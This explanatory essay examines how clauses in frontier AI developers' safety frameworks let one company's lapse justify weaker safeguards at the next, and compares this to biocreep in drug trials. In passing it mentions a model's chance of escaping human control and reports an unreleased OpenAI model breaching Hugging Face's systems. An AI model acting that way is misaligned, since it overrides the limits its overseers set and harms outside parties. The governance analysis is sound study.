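# When one AI developer's crossing of a danger threshold lowers the bar for the next

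## What it means for a bar to ratchet down

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies that name levels of dangerous ability and promise stronger protections once a model reaches them. Some of these policies also allow the company to relax its protections when a rival has released a comparable model without them. Any one such allowance may be reasonable, but together they could let each company's lapse justify the next, until the promised protections no longer constrain anyone. The bar ratchets down when rivals' crossings repeatedly lower it and nothing raises it again, just as a mechanical ratchet turns only one way.

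### Thresholds, safeguards and safety frameworks

The published policy is called a *safety framework*. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organization that tests AI models, counted twelve such frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Nine of the twelve contained *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. *Safeguards* are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users, and protecting its files against theft.

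The usual example is help with making a biological weapon. The OpenAI framework in METR's survey sets one threshold at a model that gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. If tests show that a model can do this, OpenAI commits to not releasing it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

It is hard to establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Laws and treaties forbid having people attempt the dangerous task itself, so researchers set a harmless task that resembles it, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers handled the uncertainty in 2025. Anthropic had not shown that its model Claude Opus 4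 had crossed the threshold, but released it under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show this. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5-Thinking.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the main industry body, separates the level of ability that triggers concern from the level of remaining risk at which a developer may proceed once its safeguards are in place. A developer's *bar* is what it requires before it proceeds. It can lower the bar by raising the threshold for concern or by accepting weaker safeguards at the existing threshold.

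In most cases the developer sets its own danger thresholds. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not airlines or manufacturers, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers choose the thresholds in it. These thresholds are also mostly expressed in words. Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation or nuclear power, so much depends on the meaning of words like "meaningful" and "small".

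### Risk compared with what

Absolute risk is the total risk in a world that contains the model, such as the likelihood of a biological attack. Marginal risk is the difference the model makes compared with a *baseline* situation. Developers reasonably rely on marginal risk because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data for estimating the total, whereas a laboratory can compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. For open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure.

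Everything then depends on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, distinguish four:

1. Human performance. Does the model troubleshoot a virology procedure better than a trained virologist?
2. The world at a past date. How much further does a novice get with the model than with the tools of 2021 or 2023?
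3. The developer's own previous model. How much more help does the new release give than the last one?
4. A competitor's model. How much does the new release add to what a rival already sells?

A past date is a *fixed baseline* because no later release can change what tools existed in 2021. Human performance is also fixed, as long as the people in the comparison work without AI. The third and fourth are *moving baselines*, which shift every time a developer releases a model. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a coarser distinction, between a world without modern AI systems and a world that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean.

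A single framework can use both kinds. OpenAI measures its biological threshold against the tools of 2021, but its framework also has a *competitor-relative clause*, a passage that lets a rival's conduct change the developer's requirements. So a baseline date does not prove the bar is fixed. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit comparison with competitors in at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025.

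A moving baseline can also raise standards. European transport regulators apply a rule known as "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That rule gets stricter as trains get safer. The competitor baseline in AI can lower standards because it allows comparison with the worst model on the market rather than the best.

### If the danger is already out there

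The case for competitor-relative clauses is that once a rival has released a model that can help a novice make a weapon, with poor safeguards or none, anyone who wants that help can get it from the rival. Strict safeguards on a second, equally able model then deny an attacker almost nothing, but they still take engineering time, delay the release and perhaps drive away customers. On this argument, the second developer may as well relax its safeguards.

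This is a serious argument. The Frontier Model Forum makes a version of it when it warns that a fixed historical standard could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with less, and might prove unsustainable without common rules. Biosecurity offers a precedent of sorts, which Williams and colleagues mention: where several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds comparatively little risk. (Those laboratories operate under strict outside oversight, which AI developers mostly do not.)

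Even for a single decision, though, the argument depends on several conditions. The developer must know that the rival's model has the ability and lacks the safeguards, but it can usually judge only from public documents and the model's visible behavior. The attacker must know that the rival's model can help and be able to switch to it easily, which is less clear if it is an open-weight model that he has to run himself. And the two models must not be more useful together than either is alone, a condition that Williams and colleagues think unlikely to hold.

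The argument also applies far better to misuse than to accidents, because each new model adds its own risk of accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same flaw harms more people. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%.

Even if all the conditions hold, the reasoning can still go wrong when everybody uses it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* shows how with a calculation. The commenter imagines three developers, each 80% likely to build an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first to build one decides the outcome, and that developer has a 10% chance of having made its system safe enough. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third developer adds 2.88 percentage points. The commenter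 was correcting the post, which had supposed that one developer's share of the risk would be something like a third or a tenth of the total.

But the three developers are interchangeable, so each can truthfully say that, given the other two, it adds only 2.88 points. Together, the three claims account for less than 9 of the 89 points. The other 80 are not part of any developer's marginal risk, so a rule based only on each developer's own margin will always miss them. The numbers are invented and extreme, and the effect weakens when the risks are small and separate, because the margins then add up to nearly the total.

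The problem grows over time, because once the second developer has relaxed its standard, its model becomes part of what is "already out there", and the third developer measures from that baseline. A developer can also relax its standard before any rival acts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers a baseline that includes the systems competitors are expected to release, and warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it reasons that the others will.

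### Four conditions for a ratchet

A lowered bar is a ratchet only if all four of these hold:

1. A rival's crossing changes the developer's own rule.
2. Lowering the bar is easier than raising it.
3. There is no floor, meaning no level below which the bar may not go whatever rivals do.
4. The step repeats: a release made under a lowered bar counts as a crossing for the next developer.

The second condition needs explaining. A developer can relax a safeguard alone and save money at once. To restore the safeguard, it has to spend that money again, perhaps while its rivals do not. Some releases cannot be reversed at all. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close a model once it is open.

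Three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have models that have passed the threshold for biological weapons. All three test their safeguards the same way. Experts put 1,000 disguised dangerous requests to the model and count how many get a useful answer. Each developer's framework sets the limit at 10. But once a rival sells a model with a count above 10, the framework lets the developer go up to 5 above the worst rival's count, on the ground that 5 more in 1,000 adds little to what is already available.

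Alder, in a hurry, breaks its own rule and ships at 20. Birch may now ship at 25, and does, which allows Cedar to ship at 30. Alder's next model comes out at 35, followed by Birch's at 40, Cedar's at 45 and Alder's at 50. This seventh model answers five times as many dangerous requests as the frameworks originally allowed. Only the first release broke a rule, because each of the other six stayed within 5 of the worst model then on sale.

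Now take the conditions away one at a time.

Without the first, Birch and Cedar stay at 10 whatever Alder does. Alder is in breach of its own policy, but the harm is limited to its one bad model.

Removing the second means that a relaxation lapses when the crossing that justified it ends. If Alder repairs its filters and gets back to 10 just after Cedar has gone to 30, Birch has to return to 10 because its 25 depended on Alder's 20, and Cedar has to follow because its 30 depended on Birch's 25. A clause that only recalculates from whatever is on sale would not reverse anything, because Birch's 25 and Cedar's 30 would each justify the other. This is the weakest of the four remedies. It can reverse the slide but does not prevent it while Alder's model stays on the market, and if Alder had released open weights, no repair would be possible.

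With a floor, say a maximum count of 30 that no clause can override, Birch goes to 25, Cedar goes to 30, and everybody stops. There is still a limit, though it is three times laxer than the original promise.

The frameworks can remove the fourth condition by not counting a release made under the clause as a crossing. Only Alder's original 20 then matters, and Birch and Cedar both stop at 25. Some real clauses require the developer to stay somewhat stricter than the rival, which has a similar effect. Birch and Cedar could then go to 19 at most, and the count would not pass 20 until some developer again made a release that the clause did not allow.

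### Sudden and gradual forms

That last variant still permits a steep fall. Suppose Alder strips out its filters and ships at 600. Birch and Cedar may now go to 599, and both can truthfully say they are more careful than Alder. Williams and colleagues call this the "race to the bottom" form, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. Once a single company defects, the others may all lower their standards within weeks. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that irresponsible actors might release risky models and so shift "baselines for all actors".

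In the gradual form, no developer has to defect. Developers make small increases in risk, each defensible when compared with existing models, and the increases add up. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, go further and warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily make overall risk grow exponentially. Risk grows this way if the allowance is a percentage of the current level instead of a fixed 5. They see some use in comparing a new model with others to assess the marginal risk of a release, but they object to making that the only comparison, and above all to judging each open-weight release by the one before.

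*Marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can also defeat the test itself by releasing more often, which lowers its marginal risk at every stage without slowing its pace. If the baseline is the developer's own last model and risk may rise by at most 5 per release, a single jump from 25 to 45 fails the test, but four releases that each add 5 pass it.

An observer can find a sudden fall in the bar by watching the worst model on the market, and can identify when it happened and which developer caused it. A gradual fall has no single date or developer responsible, and can be detected only by measuring the latest models against a fixed baseline.

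### Changes that are not a ratchet

A corrected bar can look just like a ratcheted one from outside, because both can appear as a looser number in a revised framework. Suppose Birch finds that its test had been counting vague answers as useful, and that only 9 of 25 recorded successes would have helped anybody. It can loosen the old number without tolerating any more danger than before. Or suppose Cedar builds a filter so good that it can drop its manual review of suspicious accounts and still let through fewer than 10 requests in 1,000. It has then removed a safeguard without lowering its bar. Changes outside the model can also reduce the danger. If the companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their orders reliably, the same answer from the same model would do less harm.

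None of these changes depends on what a rival did, so they don't meet the first condition. A rough test is whether the developer would have made the same change if no competitor had released anything. Suppose a developer added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution and later shows that its model never had the dangerous ability. By that test, it can remove the safeguards without starting a ratchet, even if every rival does the same in the same month.

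## Reading a safety framework for clauses that depend on rivals

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer would have changed its rules without pressure from rivals. But they can check its safety framework in advance to see whether the rules allow changes in response to rivals. The relevant passages are usually short, sometimes half a sentence in a twenty-page document, and a reader who skims only the headings will miss most of them.

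### Where the passages are

The easiest clause to find is in section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under the heading "Marginal risk". Williams and colleagues collected the wording of the six companies they had identified. Google DeepMind's comparisons with other developers were in its introduction and its security recommendations. Microsoft's was in its description of how it assesses risk, and Meta's and Amazon's were in the thresholds themselves.

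It helps to search the whole document for words such as "another", "comparable", "equivalent", "similar", "marginal", "uniquely" and "publicly available". "Existing" and "currently" are easy to overlook but matter just as much, because a comparison with "currently available" tools has a moving baseline unless it gives a date. OpenAI avoids this in its biological threshold by specifying the tools available in 2021.

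The next step is to compare the framework with its previous version, because companies' own summaries of changes are unreliable. OpenAI's change log lists its new section as a step to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", but the company's first framework, from 2023, did not compare its models with competitors'. Summaries can also leave out improvements. When Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's third version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, they described a new threshold for manipulation and a sharper risk assessment, but did not mention that the company had deleted a sentence making its protocols depend on other developers' conduct.

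### Five questions for each clause

1. What triggers it? It may be a rival's release, a rival's plans, or just the fact that rivals have promised nothing.
2. What proof does the developer need? Some wording demands evidence about the rival's model, and some leaves the matter to the developer's opinion.
3. How far may the bar fall?
4. Whom must the developer tell?
5. What brings the bar back up?

When assessing a ratchet, the most important questions are whether the framework limits how far the bar can drop and whether it provides for raising the bar again. If it does neither, a single well-proven crossing can lower the bar permanently, even when the trigger is strict.

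The table applies the questions to the wording of each passage. "None" means that the passage itself contains no such requirement.

| Clause | Trigger | Proof | Floor | Whom to tell | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A "clearly bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe | None | None | Governments, through consultation | None |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | None | None | The US government, with a case for regulation | None, unless regulation follows |
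| OpenAI, section 4.3, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Stricter than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk | The public | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protocols | None | None | Nobody | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models of similar ability have weaker security | None | None | Nobody | None |
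| Meta, 2025 | Another model would enable the same threat | A finding that the threat does not depend on Meta's model | None | Nobody | Automatic, if the other model disappears |
| Microsoft and Amazon, 2025 | Better tools become available | A comparison with those tools | None | Nobody | Automatic, if the tools disappear |

### Anthropic: from an emergency to a small increment

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made an exception for an "extreme emergency". The company might loosen its restrictions if, for example, "a clearly bad actor" was building ever more powerful AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent the catastrophe. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments. A competitor with weak misuse filters would not come close to meeting that description.

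In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a much broader clause. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic kept the clause in its May 2025 revision and has since replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

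The new clause was broader and rested on a different justification. In 2023, loosening the rules had to help avert a catastrophe, but from 2024 it only had to do little additional harm, a standard that many ordinary commercial situations might meet. Anthropic also didn't require anyone to check that the harm would be small. It wrote that it might act "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", which assumes that the rival's actions make the increase small. That may be false for accidents, where each additional model brings its own risk.

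The words "on track" also create a problem when two developers have clauses like this one. If each believes the other is about to cross the line, both can relax their safeguards before either has released anything.

On the other hand, this is the only one of these clauses with a mechanism for raising the bar across the industry. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate, though it could keep its own bar lowered until that effort succeeded.

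### OpenAI: four conditions and a side door

OpenAI's section 4.3 is the most demanding of these clauses. It applies when another developer develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two threshold levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself on four conditions:

- It can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
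- It judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
- It keeps its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions rule out acting on a rumor or in secret. They do less to limit how far the bar may fall, because both limits depend on the rival. OpenAI can easily be more careful than a very careless rival, and such a rival also increases the existing danger, so a given relaxation by OpenAI adds proportionally less to it. The framework also defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Read literally, the second condition does not cover an adjustment that made smaller disasters more likely.

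The clause in section 4.3 also covers Critical models, the most dangerous category. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, such as terrorism with known pathogens, whereas a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI's normal rule for Critical capability is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but under this clause a rival's conduct could loosen even that rule. When the framework came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Before that, the company had said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

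A less conspicuous passage, in section 4.2, may matter more in practice. It covers the ordinary decision, before any High model is released, about whether the model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, bases its answer partly on "the baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with "any public evidence" of their safeguards. Section 4.2 contains none of the four conditions, so the group doesn't need rigorous confirmation, doesn't have to announce anything, and doesn't have to stay stricter than the rival.

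Section 4.2 does not specify whether this evidence should lead to stronger or weaker safeguards. A committee could reason that a more dangerous world calls for stronger ones, but it could also decide that weaker ones are now "sufficient", which would lower the bar without anyone invoking section 4.3. An auditor should therefore ask for the internal reports on safeguards and check whether other companies' models influenced the conclusion.

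The people who make these judgments all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. The company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, although the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's framework makes a lowered bar easier to notice because it measures biological capability against the tools of 2021. A rival's release therefore cannot remove a model's High rating. If OpenAI asked for weaker safeguards, it would still have to call the model High, and an outsider could see that the safeguards had weakened while the rating had not changed.

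### Which OpenAI text applies

OpenAI now has two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company complies with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It contains no clause that lowers safeguards because of rivals. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added protections. But the new framework did not replace the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

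Oddly, the permission to relax safeguards when rivals do is in one document, while OpenAI designates the other, newer one as its framework under California law. A relaxation that met all the conditions of section 4.3 could still breach the newer framework if it left too much risk. It is hard to say how much protection this gives, because OpenAI itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

The older framework is due for replacement. In August 2026, after one of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a text that mostly dates from 2023. The clause on rivals is newer than that. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*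 still applied the Preparedness Framework and linked to the company's announcement of it from April 2025. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework to codify" its newer practices. Section 4.3 therefore seems to have survived at least until that autumn.

That matters because the part about Critical models is no longer hypothetical. In April 2025 OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. According to the September post, Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If a rival now released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, that release would meet the trigger.

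### Google DeepMind: depending on what others promise

Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, did not mention competitors' conduct. The second, of February 2025, stated that the company's adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This trigger is unusually easy to meet, because it requires only that others haven't adopted similar protocols, which is normal in a young industry. No rival has to build or release anything dangerous. The sentence also set no lower limit, so by its terms Google DeepMind could have dropped the protocols altogether.

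The company tightened the framework in September 2025 by removing that sentence, but other comparisons stayed. In the same version, Google DeepMind wrote that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It also allowed itself to adjust the recommended security for a model if its abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of "publicly available" models with weaker security.

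That last provision mainly concerns the theft of a model's files. The argument for comparison is fairly strong there, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if he can download an equally capable one. Williams and colleagues note that the European code of practice appears to permit comparisons with open models for security, but is less clear about whether developers may make them for safety in general. The weak point is the phrase "publicly available", which could cover a model that customers can use only through a website, even though its files are still worth stealing.

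Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17, 2026. In an update to their announcement, Flynn and colleagues say the company added a lower set of capability levels to catch less extreme risks sooner and gave more detail on how it manages risk. They report no change to the comparisons with other developers. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version an improvement overall but criticized it for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. That criticism also applies to the comparisons, since Google DeepMind itself decides which capabilities are "meaningfully different".

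### Meta: a threshold that moves by itself

All the clauses discussed so far require somebody to decide that a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards, but Meta's February 2025 framework required no such decision. Meta based its thresholds on whether AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario such as a biological attack. According to the framework's appendix, a model reaches the critical threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

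Suppose an attack is possible only with the help of a highly capable model, and Meta's is the only one. The attack would not occur without Meta's model, so the model is critical. Then a rival releases a model that can give the same help. The attack would now occur even without Meta's model, so Meta's model is no longer critical. The rival's model is not critical either, because the attack would also occur without it, using Meta's.

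Let *n* be the number of available models that can each make the attack possible. The danger exists whenever *n* is 1 or more. But removing a single model prevents the attack only when *n* is exactly 1, so a model counts as critical under the test only in that case. When *n* rises from 1 to 2, the danger stays the same or grows, but the number of critical models falls from one to zero.

In this case, the developer can follow its framework without invoking an exception and truthfully report that its model is below the threshold. An outsider who watches for announcements of weakened safeguards will see none, because the framework never called for the safeguards. Meta's own releases can have the same effect, because if it has already published the files of one such model, its next one is not unique either.

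In the main text, Meta asked what "frontier AI" would uniquely enable. On a milder reading, this could mean AI as a whole compared with a world without it, so a second model would not change the answer. The definition in the appendix is evidence against that reading because it refers to a "particular model". Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

Courts have dealt with this pattern before. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who became ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine. Some legal systems hold all the operators liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they all helped to cause.

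Meta's test has one advantage over the permissions in other frameworks. If the rival withdraws its model, Meta's becomes unique again and the threshold automatically applies again. This cannot happen if the rival's model is open-weight, because the developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

In April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". For any model Meta has released since then, the first thing to check is whether a threshold in the new text still depends on what one particular model adds.

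### Microsoft and Amazon: the undated comparison

Microsoft and Amazon use softer wording that can have a similar effect. Microsoft considers how much capability a model adds "over and above currently available tools and information", expressly including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search".

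In a hypothetical example, 5% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with an internet search, 30% with the best open-weight model and 33% with the new model. The new model's developer could honestly report that it adds 28 percentage points over an internet search, or that it adds 3 over what is "currently available".

Amazon's example of a tool is a search engine, which suggests that it had a world without advanced AI in mind. But it did not exclude AI models, and "existing" has no date, so the tools that count could change each year. Microsoft's wording is worse because it more clearly lets rivals' models lower the bar. The effect is softened because the comparison is one part of a broader assessment that also covers possible safeguards and conditions in society.

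One kind of clause can also affect how another applies. Williams and colleagues point out that other companies measure risk against models that include Meta's. If Meta releases a model's weights because the model is not "uniquely enabling", that model becomes one of the open-weight models Microsoft compares its own against.

The framework of a company not on this list may still contain such language. Williams and colleagues counted "at least six" companies. They did not include xAI, Nvidia or Cohere, although all three had published frameworks by then.

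### Why the clauses appeared within six months

The broader clauses all date from a short period. Anthropic's came in October 2024, those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in February 2025, and OpenAI's in April 2025. The companies may have copied one another, and the clauses may have spread as a kind of ratchet.

The four February clauses have a simpler explanation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that month, and Google DeepMind updated its own on February 4. Companies writing frameworks for the same deadline would also produce their clauses at the same time.

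But the deadline explains only the timing. Cohere, Naver and G42 had made the same promise in Seoul, yet Williams and colleagues identified no comparison with competitors in those companies' frameworks. The deadline also doesn't account for Anthropic or OpenAI, which had both published frameworks in 2023. Anthropic revised its policy four months before the deadline, and OpenAI revised its framework two months after it.

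The evidence of copying is strongest for OpenAI. In its footnotes, OpenAI acknowledges that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. So its staff had studied two documents with rival-dependent wording shortly before they wrote their own. Section 4.3 also resembles Anthropic's clause in structure. In both, if another developer crosses a threshold without "comparable" (for Anthropic, "equivalent") safeguards, the company may lower its own but must make a public acknowledgment. OpenAI mostly added restrictions, so if it was copying, it made the clause stricter.

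The February texts look less like copies. Google DeepMind made its protocols depend on adoption by others, Meta defined a threshold by uniqueness, and Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with available tools. OpenAI credits METR with the first proposal for this kind of policy, and METR had suggested escape-clause language before any of these texts appeared, so later authors did not need to take it from a competitor.

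Another common cause, which seems at least as important as the Seoul deadline, is that by early 2025 the promises were about to become burdensome. OpenAI wrote that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would. It also mentioned the growing number of companies building such models. While a threshold is distant, a promise about it requires nothing of the company yet, so the company has little reason to think about exceptions. Once the threshold is near and there are many rivals, the question of what happens if they don't follow becomes pressing for every company at once. This would produce similar clauses without any copying, though the explanation is an inference from the timing and OpenAI's remarks, and no company has given it as the reason.

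### The companies' reasons and GovAI's objections

The companies' stated reasons concern public safety. Anthropic argued that its contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI wrote that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce the danger. Google DeepMind's reason, that some protections work only if everybody adopts them, is closer to an argument about collective action.

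No framework mentions money, but Williams and colleagues suspect that it matters. They add that strict safety can also benefit a company commercially, by attracting customers and skilled staff and by preparing the company for later regulation. This makes the commercial case for relaxing safety measures weaker than it looks, though a company in a close race may not want to wait for those benefits.

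Their main objection is that the companies cannot establish the facts their clauses depend on. A developer has to show that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. Developers struggle to determine whether even their own models are dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Published test results may come from different methods or make the model look better than it is. Safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and may achieve the same protection with different techniques. Joint testing could help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have run safety evaluations together. But the frameworks do not explain how the companies would compare models and safeguards.

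A developer that overestimates how capable a rival's model is, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, can wrongly conclude that it may relax its own safeguards. The opposite mistakes only leave its safeguards stricter than necessary. Since relaxing them saves money, people inside the company have little reason to look for the first kind of mistake.

Williams and colleagues raise a legal worry that should especially interest a board. If a company identifies a danger, installs a safeguard and then weakens it because of a competitor, it can hardly claim afterward that any resulting harm was unforeseeable. They also find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

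Writing the exception down still has some value. A developer without a written exception may abandon its promise under pressure anyway, without having to meet any conditions or announce the change. OpenAI's four conditions are better than that. But if a developer relaxes its safeguards because a rival's careless model leaves little to protect, that reason ends when the rival fixes or withdraws the model. Neither Anthropic's 2024 clause nor OpenAI's section 4.3 requires the company to restore its safeguards at that point.

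## Working out how far a chain of small allowances can go

When developers can relax their safeguards repeatedly and never have to restore them, the total relaxation matters more than the size of any single step. The total is easy to calculate in principle, but in practice it depends on how strictly someone tests each step. There are real examples of such chains in medicine and arms control.

### Adding up the allowances

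Suppose a standard treatment cures 80% of patients. A new one has fewer side effects, so a regulator will accept it as long as its cure rate is no more than 5 percentage points lower. It cures 75% and becomes the standard. Its replacement cures 70%, and the next three cure 65%, 60% and 55%. All five passed the test, yet the last is 25 points worse than the original. If half of all patients would recover without any treatment, the original added 30 points and the fifth replacement adds only 5, so a sixth could pass while adding nothing.

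Comparing the fifth replacement directly with the original would reveal the problem, and a trial with 100 patients on each would very probably be enough. Running each test more carefully would not reveal it, because every result is correct.

If each step may lose up to *d*, then *n* steps can lose up to *n* × *d*. A rule may instead set the allowance as a share of the current level. Drug regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the old one's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. Under that rule, a benefit of 30 points can fall to 15, then to 7.5, and to less than 1 after five steps.

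When each release is allowed a percentage increase in risk over the last, the allowance grows as the risk grows. If a model answers 10 out of 1,000 disguised dangerous requests and each release answers 10% more than the last, the first step adds only 1. After 25 steps the count is about 108, compared with 35 if each step had added 1.

The choice of unit can make an allowance look smaller than it is. If a developer's filters go from missing 10 of every 1,000 dangerous requests to missing 15, 50% more get through. But the developer can report that its filters now block 98.5% of dangerous requests instead of 99%, which sounds like almost no change.

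These totals are upper limits, since many newcomers won't use their whole allowance. A rough estimate is the allowance multiplied by the number of successive releases that reset the comparison and by the average share of the allowance that developers use. Three developers that each release four models a year could reset the comparison twelve times a year. If the allowance is 5 in 1,000 and developers use a quarter of it each time, the count would rise by 15 a year.

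The choice of comparison matters more than any of these numbers. If every new treatment must come within 5 points of the best one so far, none can fall below 75%, however long the chain. The loss accumulates only if a worse treatment can become the standard for judging the next one.

### What the newcomer has to prove

A strict test makes it hard to use the full allowance. Researchers usually compare a new treatment with an existing one in a *non-inferiority trial*, in which the new treatment's makers must show with high confidence that any loss of effectiveness is smaller than the permitted margin. Because results vary by chance, the measured loss has to be somewhat below the margin.

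With the same 5-point margin and 1,000 patients on each treatment, a new treatment that is as good as the old one passes about 80% of the time. One that is 2 points worse passes a little under 40% of the time, and one that is 5 points worse passes only 2.5% of the time. The chance that five treatments in a row, each 5 points worse than the last, all pass at the first attempt is about one in a hundred million.

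That is too reassuring, because companies try many treatments and doctors only see the ones that pass. If companies test forty treatments at each stage, all 5 points worse, one should pass on average. Bad treatments also pass more easily when trials are poorly run. If 10% of the patients in a trial end up on the other group's treatment, the two groups look more alike than they should. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* puts the chance of wrongly accepting the new treatment in that case at up to 8–10%, instead of 2.5%.

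If the burden of proof is reversed, a newcomer passes unless somebody shows that it is more than 5 points worse. In the same trial, a treatment that is 5 points worse then passes 97.5% of the time, and one that is 8 points worse passes about 65% of the time. With only 100 patients on each treatment, the one that is 8 points worse passes about 93% of the time. Poor evidence therefore helps the newcomer, instead of counting against it as it does under the strict rule.

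A developer reverses the burden of proof in this way if it relaxes its safeguards because nobody has shown that doing so adds much risk. OpenAI's section 4.3 makes this possible, because the company itself judges the added risk.

### Biocreep in simulated drug trials

Statisticians call the gradual loss of benefit over a series of such trials *biocreep*. They had mostly discussed it as a theoretical possibility until Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated it in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010) to find out when it would happen.

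Each simulated sequence had eleven trials. The first compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo suffered the event the trial counted, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. The other ten each compared a new drug with the current standard. The new drug won approval if the results showed with high confidence that it kept at least half of the standard's effect. If it also looked better than the standard, it became the new standard. Everson-Stewart and Emerson ran 1,000 sequences for each set of assumptions about how good the new drugs were, how much they varied and how many events each trial counted. They classed a drug as ineffective if the placebo rate was at most 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and as harmful if patients did worse on it than on a placebo.

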